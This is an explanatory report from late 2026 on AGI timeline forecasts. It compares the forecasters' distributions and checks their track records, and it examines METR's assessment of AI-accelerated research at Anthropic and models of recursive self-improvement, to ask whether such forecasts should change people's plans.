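# Do AGI timelines call for action, or for carrying on as before?

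## What is being asked, and what the forecasts say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers hold that it already exists, some expect it in 2027, and many put it around the middle of the century or later. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or another named level of AI, will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord repeats Helen Toner's observation that a "short" timeline used to mean ten to twenty years, and that many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in about that time.

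These estimates matter outside the field because ordinary commitments run over the same years. A doctorate can take five years, a mortgage twenty-five and a pension forty. Anyone who takes on one of these is making assumptions about what the world will look like at the end of it, and a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2050 bears on those assumptions. This report is about whether such a forecast is reason enough for people to change what they do.

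Much of the argument concerns what will happen if things "continue on the current trajectory", a phrase with three meanings. It can mean that AI research goes on as it does now, with companies improving their systems largely by scaling (using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods). It can mean that public policy stays as it is, with no law or treaty forcing a slowdown. Or it can mean that a person keeps their current plans, such as their job and savings. Any of these can change without the others. For example, governments could halt frontier research while a nurse keeps her job.

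Forecasters who give the earliest dates assume that research and policy will both stay on course. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They then urge the industry to pause or slow down substantially, so their date applies only if the industry ignores their advice. The date also does not answer the nurse's question, because a plan depends on what she wants and what she can affect as well as on what is coming.

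### One date and many possible dates

A forecaster who thinks carefully about AGI does not have a date in mind so much as a distribution, a spread of probabilities over possible dates. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 30% between 2040 and 2069, and 20% later than that or never. Her probabilities add up to 50% at the end of 2039. That is her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. A second forecaster gives the same four periods 5%, 45%, 40% and 10%. His median is also the end of 2039, yet he thinks arrival before 2030 only a quarter as likely as she does. For someone about to start a four-year degree, that difference may matter more than the median they share. (Neither forecaster has an average date, because "never" has no date to average.)

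Real forecasts show the same thing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a distribution in August for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than do without AI for coding:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
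| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians differ by about two years, the dates in the 10% column by five months, and those in the last column by forty years. The forecasters nearly agree that the milestone could come very soon, but they disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't.

Ord objects to naming a single year. He cites an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. He considers that a better summary than "four years", which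 almost everyone hears as "three to five". Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### The forecasts that stand in December 2026

Four bodies of forecasts come up most often in public argument, and they differ in who answers as well as in what they answer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Its November forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The group moved its dates mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.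 Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the panel's latest published answers on AGI. Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from anyone who signs up. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has demanding criteria, including a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, according to a mirror of the question on Manifold, a rival site. A companion question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has less demanding criteria.

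Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The latest edition is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

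| Source | What has to arrive | Issued | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 10 November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 10 November 2026 | 35 to 65% before 2028 | As above |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2 June 2026 (answers from April and May) | 80% before 2100; median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 | The dates assume arrival before 2100 |
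| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2 June 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2047 | The same |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions | "Weakly general" AI | 26 July 2026 | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions | "General" AI, publicly announced | 26 July 2026 | Median October 2032 | None |
| Portfolio on the survey by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | September 2026 (answers from December 2024) | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (the 2023 wording) |
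| Portfolio on the survey by AI Impacts | Full automation of every occupation is possible | September 2026 (answers from December 2024) | 50% by 2098 | As above |

The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their unconditional chance of AGI is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). It reaches 50% when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate sets of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of its panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which may happen later than AGI itself. A footnote to the same post gives another definition, in which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

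The Metaculus medians have been moving later. In October 2025, the median for general AI was November 2031, and the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2027 to April 2042. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026 shows September 2032. The median for weakly general AI moved from May 2027 to August 2028 in the year to July 2026. All these readings predate November, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

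The table omits the well-known prediction "AGI 2027" because nobody could say what would make it true. It is the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich does not define it.

### How much of the gap is disagreement

The table runs from 2027 to 2098. Some of that distance would vanish if everyone answered the same question on the same day.

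Forecasts can differ by half a century depending on how the question is worded. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the point at which every occupation could be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second would come 56 years after the first. According to Portfolio, the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large but thinks that definitions and phrasing explain part of it. The 2023 edition also had a large gap, with dates of 2047 and 2116. These gaps are evidence of how unsettled the respondents' views are, and a reason to be wary of relying heavily on either 2042 or 2098.

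Forecasts also differ in the milestone they use. A company might have a superhuman AI researcher but no system that could replace its lawyers. The AI Futures Project expects the gap between these milestones to be short because it expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Someone who doubts that this will happen could accept the group's date for the researcher but reject its odds for automating white-collar work. On Metaculus, the forecast dates for the easier and harder bars are about four years apart.

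The age of the answers also matters. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029; by November, he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. The expert panel answered in the spring and AI Impacts' respondents almost two years ago, so neither group had seen the evidence behind that change. The AI Impacts survey also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because it drew its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

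The two forecasts that come closest to describing the same thing are still far apart. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The expert panel gives about a 20% chance that AI able to beat the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work will arrive by 2039. If anything, the AI Futures Project sets the higher bar for ability, since its system must beat the top experts, yet it expects that system sooner. The panel's limit on cost, its requirement that the system be on sale, the wait for panellists to agree, the possibility of a deliberate slowdown and the evidence of the past half-year could explain part of the gap. Together they might plausibly account for several years. They would have to account for well over a decade to make the two forecasts compatible, which seems unlikely, so most of the gap looks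 like real disagreement.

Surveys that ask different people the same question also find disagreement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic, their own employer or publisher, whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff said yes. The staff know the technology better than most people but also have a stake in it, so the gap does not show who is right. Researchers can even disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small October poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22% said that it does and another 24% expected it within two years. All of them were given the same definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.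 Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley, although a climber walking into it could not say exactly when she entered.

Forecasters disagree partly about what today's measurements mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such people can expect similar scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and still forecast very different timelines, because one thinks the scores are a better guide to general ability than the other does. More test results will not settle such a dispute unless the two first agree on what the tests measure.

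Someone deciding how to respond to AGI timelines has four questions to answer. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the present path of research lead to AGI? If it runs out somewhere short of that, forecasts that extrapolate from it lose their footing, and any date has to rest on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.
2. How far can anyone trust a date? 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, rates none of the forecasts as especially reliable, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most recent ones erred on the slow side.
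3. Would the date change a choice? A person who would take the same job and save the same money whether AGI came in 2028 or 2050 has no need to find out which is right.
4. If it would, which response is better: attending to one's own work, family, money and health, or trying to change how people develop and govern AI?

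## Judging whether present research leads to AGI

People who say that AI companies are on the path to AGI may mean any of three things. The *scaling claim* is that scaling today's methods will be enough. The *research claim*, which is weaker, is that today's methods may fall short but the companies will get there because they keep inventing new ones. The *automation claim* is that AI will soon do so much of the research that it will supply whatever is missing.

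Someone may think that no amount of computing power will turn a present-day chatbot into AGI and still expect AGI by 2030, because they expect researchers or their AI systems to find what the chatbot lacks. The best-known evidence against the present path is about scaling, whereas the forecasts that predict AGI soonest rely mostly on AI automating AI research. The two sides of the public argument are therefore often debating different questions.

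### What more computing power may not supply

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community on seventeen topics and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most (76%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The panel of researchers behind the survey named gaps such as continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), long-term planning, and episodic memory (recalling particular past events). An accountant uses all three when, after a year with a client, she remembers last spring's dispute over an invoice, plans the audit around it, and does the job better than before. A system without these capacities can read her notes,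 but it does not improve from the year's experience.

The 76% applies only to the claim about scaling. A respondent who was certain that the field would soon find better approaches could still have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and only a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the figure for AGI probably describes fewer than 475 people. Many respondents thought the missing piece was symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules, as a theorem prover does. Sixty-two percent thought that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

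The survey is also old. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as companies were releasing "reasoning models", which they train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The AAAI chapter on reasoning treats these models as one of several attempts to fix weaknesses in existing systems. A respondent could fairly have excluded them from "current approaches" then, which nobody would do now.

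Some well-known sceptics have been more specific about what current systems lack. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in late 2025 that scaling alone no longer brought steady gains, and that models generalise from examples far worse than people do. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, complained at about the same time that AI agents do not retain what users teach them. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text lack the model of the physical world that planning requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers neural networks unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data and wants to combine them with symbolic reasoning.

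The benchmark results of 2026 weaken some of these arguments more than others. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, this horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Most of the tasks are in software, and long software tasks require some planning, so the strong form of LeCun's argument has become harder to defend. It may still be right about the physical world, which those tasks leave out. Marcus can reply that an average score hides the odd failures that worry him. Karpathy's complaint holds up better, because most benchmark tasks start a model afresh, so a higher score is no evidence that it remembers last month's work. Sutskever can accept almost any benchmark progress, since part of his complaint is that models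 do better on tests than in use.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 Asterisk conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone, "without new innovations", could make AI agents reliable. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would change his mind. He would find it "super convincing", because he did not expect the cost to stay high for long.

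New methods have closed gaps before. When Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability, three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. A discovery made along the way produced that jump, where more of the same might not have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a longer record. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. (The comparison is on GPT-2's basic score for predicting text.)

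This is good support for the research claim, though past discoveries do not show when the next one will come. Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. *METR Time Horizons* expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and reasoning models rely on it. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing budget has increased it fiftyfold. After that, it can at most double the share, and further growth requires a bigger budget. Even so, the essay treats the current rate as a sign that AGI may be about three years away.

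### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for the automation claim comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work that evaluators did there between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes their account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

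METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

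A faster pace alone would be weak evidence for the automation claim, since Anthropic might simply have bought computers faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, but stresses that this number is uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

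The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also thinks that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

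Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published index supports the claim that progress sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the evidence that matters most to the automation claim. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

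Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress attracts investors, so its agreement with METR's conclusions is weak evidence for them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies it studies give it access to their models.

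The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline years, 2023 to 2025. The result also depends on unreleased models. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi concedes, someone who looks only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with a model called Mythos, and no change in the general rate.

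Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". An assistant that doubles a team's pace is still some way from being able to discover continual learning for a team that has no idea how to achieve it. The automation claim requires AI to supply what is missing, but METR's evidence is mostly about AI speeding up people who already know roughly what to try.

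In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made the more basic complaint that Anthropic had not made clear what it had asked or how long people had spent answering.

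### From a doubled pace to a tenfold one

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) used a few steps of arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that a doubled pace implies a much larger underlying change. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Cotra's estimate starts from two sources of AI progress, training computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead contributed two units and computing power one, doubling the total from three to six would raise the contribution of algorithms from two to five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 from reasonable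 assumptions and widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on experimental computing power, in a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

*rate of algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experimental computing power^½*

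If computing power for experiments keeps to its past trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. This gives Cotra's figure of 4 to 9. She then adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. After several months of fast progress, the easy discoveries have been made, and researchers must work faster still to keep up the same pace. She thinks the speed-up now needed is perhaps tenfold, but calls this very uncertain.

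Speeding up labour tenfold is a bigger change than employing ten times as many staff, because ten people cannot do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one person. Cotra compares the speed-up to giving researchers ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

The result depends mostly on the equal weights. If labour has weight *a*, making algorithmic progress *k* times as fast requires *k* to the power 1/*a* times as much labour.

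| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up if algorithms progress twice as fast | Labour speed-up if they progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments need no computing power) | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Under the Cobb-Douglas equation, an efficient company spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so the estimate would point to the bottom row, but it is a poor guide because the cost of training a model includes more than research. The form of the equation is also uncertain. It assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If researchers can do nothing useful until their experiments finish, labour alone could not have doubled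 the pace, however fast it became. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other, and they describe it as inconclusive.

The calculation also widens METR's uncertainty. If computing power and algorithms contribute equally at the start, and labour and experiments have equal weight, an overall acceleration of 1.3 times implies that labour is 2.6 times as fast, and an acceleration of 3 times implies that it is 25 times as fast. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the staff's twelvefold one is therefore less impressive than it looks. Cotra's figure comes from a range of under 3 to 25, and the staff's comes from polls that METR hardly trusts.

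The assumption that labour and experiments matter equally makes the tenfold figure large, but it also means that the next doubling of algorithmic progress takes another fourfold increase in labour, from ten times the old speed to forty. Cotra worries that AI could deliver such increases quickly, since each better model would help build the next. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on how much each gain contributes to the next, which METR's doubling does not measure directly.

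### Whether progress can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues published a model of exactly this in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment. Their lead author also works at METR, so the difference between the paper and Cotra's post is not a quarrel between insiders and outsiders. They ask when AI progress would go on speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their basic condition for it is:

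*s + r × c > 1*

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. *s* measures how much existing algorithms help people find new ones. *c* measures how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and *r* measures how much those capabilities speed up the search for more algorithms. The product of *r* and *c* is the strength of the loop through AI.

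In most industries *s* is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If *s* were 0.3 in AI, the loop would have to supply more than 0.7. With less, progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and machines. On this model, even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery made the next one hard enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too sure when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence.

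The authors quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the authors estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) came into use. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they think the figure has been rising and do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

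This is compatible with METR's doubling, which could occur with a loop on either side of the threshold. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop with about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Suppose a company improves its algorithms by hiring more people. Through better AI assistance, that gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still more than double the pace of progress, as long as the company keeps adding people and computing power from outside. This calculation treats the loop's strength as constant and ignores how long each round takes.

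The 9% figure offers little reassurance because it relies on the same kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and on older data than METR's. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right about how much their best models help, the present figure may be higher. The 15% threshold is also a rough estimate, since no company has published how it divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI assistants.

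The loop could also weaken. AI may speed up the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but help little in choosing which new designs to try. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55 and training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making that process free would only double efficiency, and any further progress would have to come from the process that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For a year or so, it would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

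Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up. By one estimate in the paper, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A researcher who has ideas ten times as fast still has to wait for machines to test them, and supplies of electricity and capital limit how quickly companies can add machines. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more machines, as already happens at individual companies. METR's tentative finding of no clear bottleneck suggests that such limits may not bind within a year, but it does not cover longer periods.

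AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A system might make its successor cheaper to train every month without getting any better at running a hospital ward, because a ward offers few quick tests of whether a decision was right and little data to learn from. METR's figures are mainly evidence about narrow capabilities, while AGI needs the broad ones. Progress in code and mathematics may also improve broad capabilities, but how much it does so is one of the main uncertainties about whether a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AGI.

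### Why "research will get there anyway" settles little

Doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI is not a good reason to dismiss the possibility of an early AGI, because few forecasts depend on scaling alone and new methods have so far kept arriving. The evidence for the automation claim is worth taking seriously, but it does not establish the claim, because it comes from one company, concerns tasks that are easy to check, and depends at the crucial point on redacted material. Present research will quite possibly lead to AGI, but it could still stall for many years on a problem such as continual learning.

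Some people who believe present research will lead to AGI conclude that nothing they do matters, and others conclude that they must act at once. Both groups skip the question of whether AGI would turn out well if nobody made a special effort to steer it.

| | The outcome is good by default | The outcome is bad by default |
|---|---|---|
| **The present path suffices** | AGI arrives and goes well without special effort. The reasons to act are personal, such as changing a career or a savings plan. | AGI arrives and does serious harm unless someone intervenes. There is a strong reason to act on AI, provided that action can still change the result. |
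| **The present path does not suffice** | AGI waits for new ideas. People who want its benefits have a reason to look for them, and others can mostly carry on. | There is more time to prevent harm, but less knowledge of what kind of system to prepare for. Early work could help, or could prepare for the wrong thing. |

The claim that research will get there anyway supports the top row but doesn't help choose a column. An optimist and a pessimist can agree on every figure from Anthropic and still recommend opposite responses. Thezvi, for example, accepts that progress may soon drive further progress, expects that this would probably end very badly, and therefore wants governments or the companies themselves to stop it. Someone who expected it to end well could accept the same figures and recommend leaving the companies alone.

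A low risk from current models does not rule out a high risk from the models they help to build. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

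The claim that "research will get there anyway" also assumes that people won't stop or delay it. METR looked only for technical obstacles, but there are others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could delay the use of AI even where the technology is ready. If research leads to AGI, it will be partly because governments and companies chose to let it continue. Anyone who uses the claim as a reason for doing nothing therefore also has to argue that the outcome will be good, or that no one's effort could improve it.

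## Deciding how far to trust a date

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, because most people think AGI hasn't arrived. The nearest substitute is to check how forecasters' shorter-term predictions about AI turned out. That shows which way they tend to err, although someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still misjudge when a machine will be able to do a lawyer's job.

### How recent forecasts turned out

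In October, Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who heard them say "in six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done well.

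| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
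| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions, in about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although checking the proof could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

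He blames his early misses on two things. At the start of 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the older trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be closer to a high one than it looks.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right so far. For someone worried about their job, this is the more relevant part of the record. Mass unemployment has not followed any of the surprising test scores, so it would have been a mistake to read them as signs that it was imminent.

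Todd is grading his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to include. He also argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so he has a reason to favor the finding that people's forecasts were too slow. But he does report his own failures, and he says his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high.

Epoch AI looked at 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that their median answers on benchmarks were mostly good. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too high on one coding test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about AI to grow much more than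 it did. It is therefore too strong to say that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least for 2025.

These 421 people were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. They predicted the 2025 results successfully, but those who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, so we cannot use skill at this kind of forecast to decide whose AGI date to believe.

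Cotra's 2020 forecast is older, more ambitious and harder to judge. She estimated how much computing power AGI might need and when companies would be able to afford it, which gave dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up but that her date was about twenty years too late. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027*, and he is comparing her forecast with newer ones, because AGI has not arrived. His evidence is stronger in another post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which describes a team at Wharton who predicted early in 2026 that METR's time horizons would level off. The next model released did not fit their curve. All growth levels off eventually, but people have often predicted that it would happen too soon.

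The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because it times people who are new to a project, and an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Naam finds a larger gap than that and thinks it is widening. His OpenAI figure includes his own correction for vague or impossible tasks, though he says this does not change his conclusions much. Writing as a guest in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

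The forecasting record is a reason to expect AI test scores to rise sooner than most people predict. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to replace workers sooner, because forecasters have so far been about right on employment, and Naam's figures may explain why rising scores have changed so little.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in more detail than most forecasters, and its dates have still moved by years in both directions.

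| Issued | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

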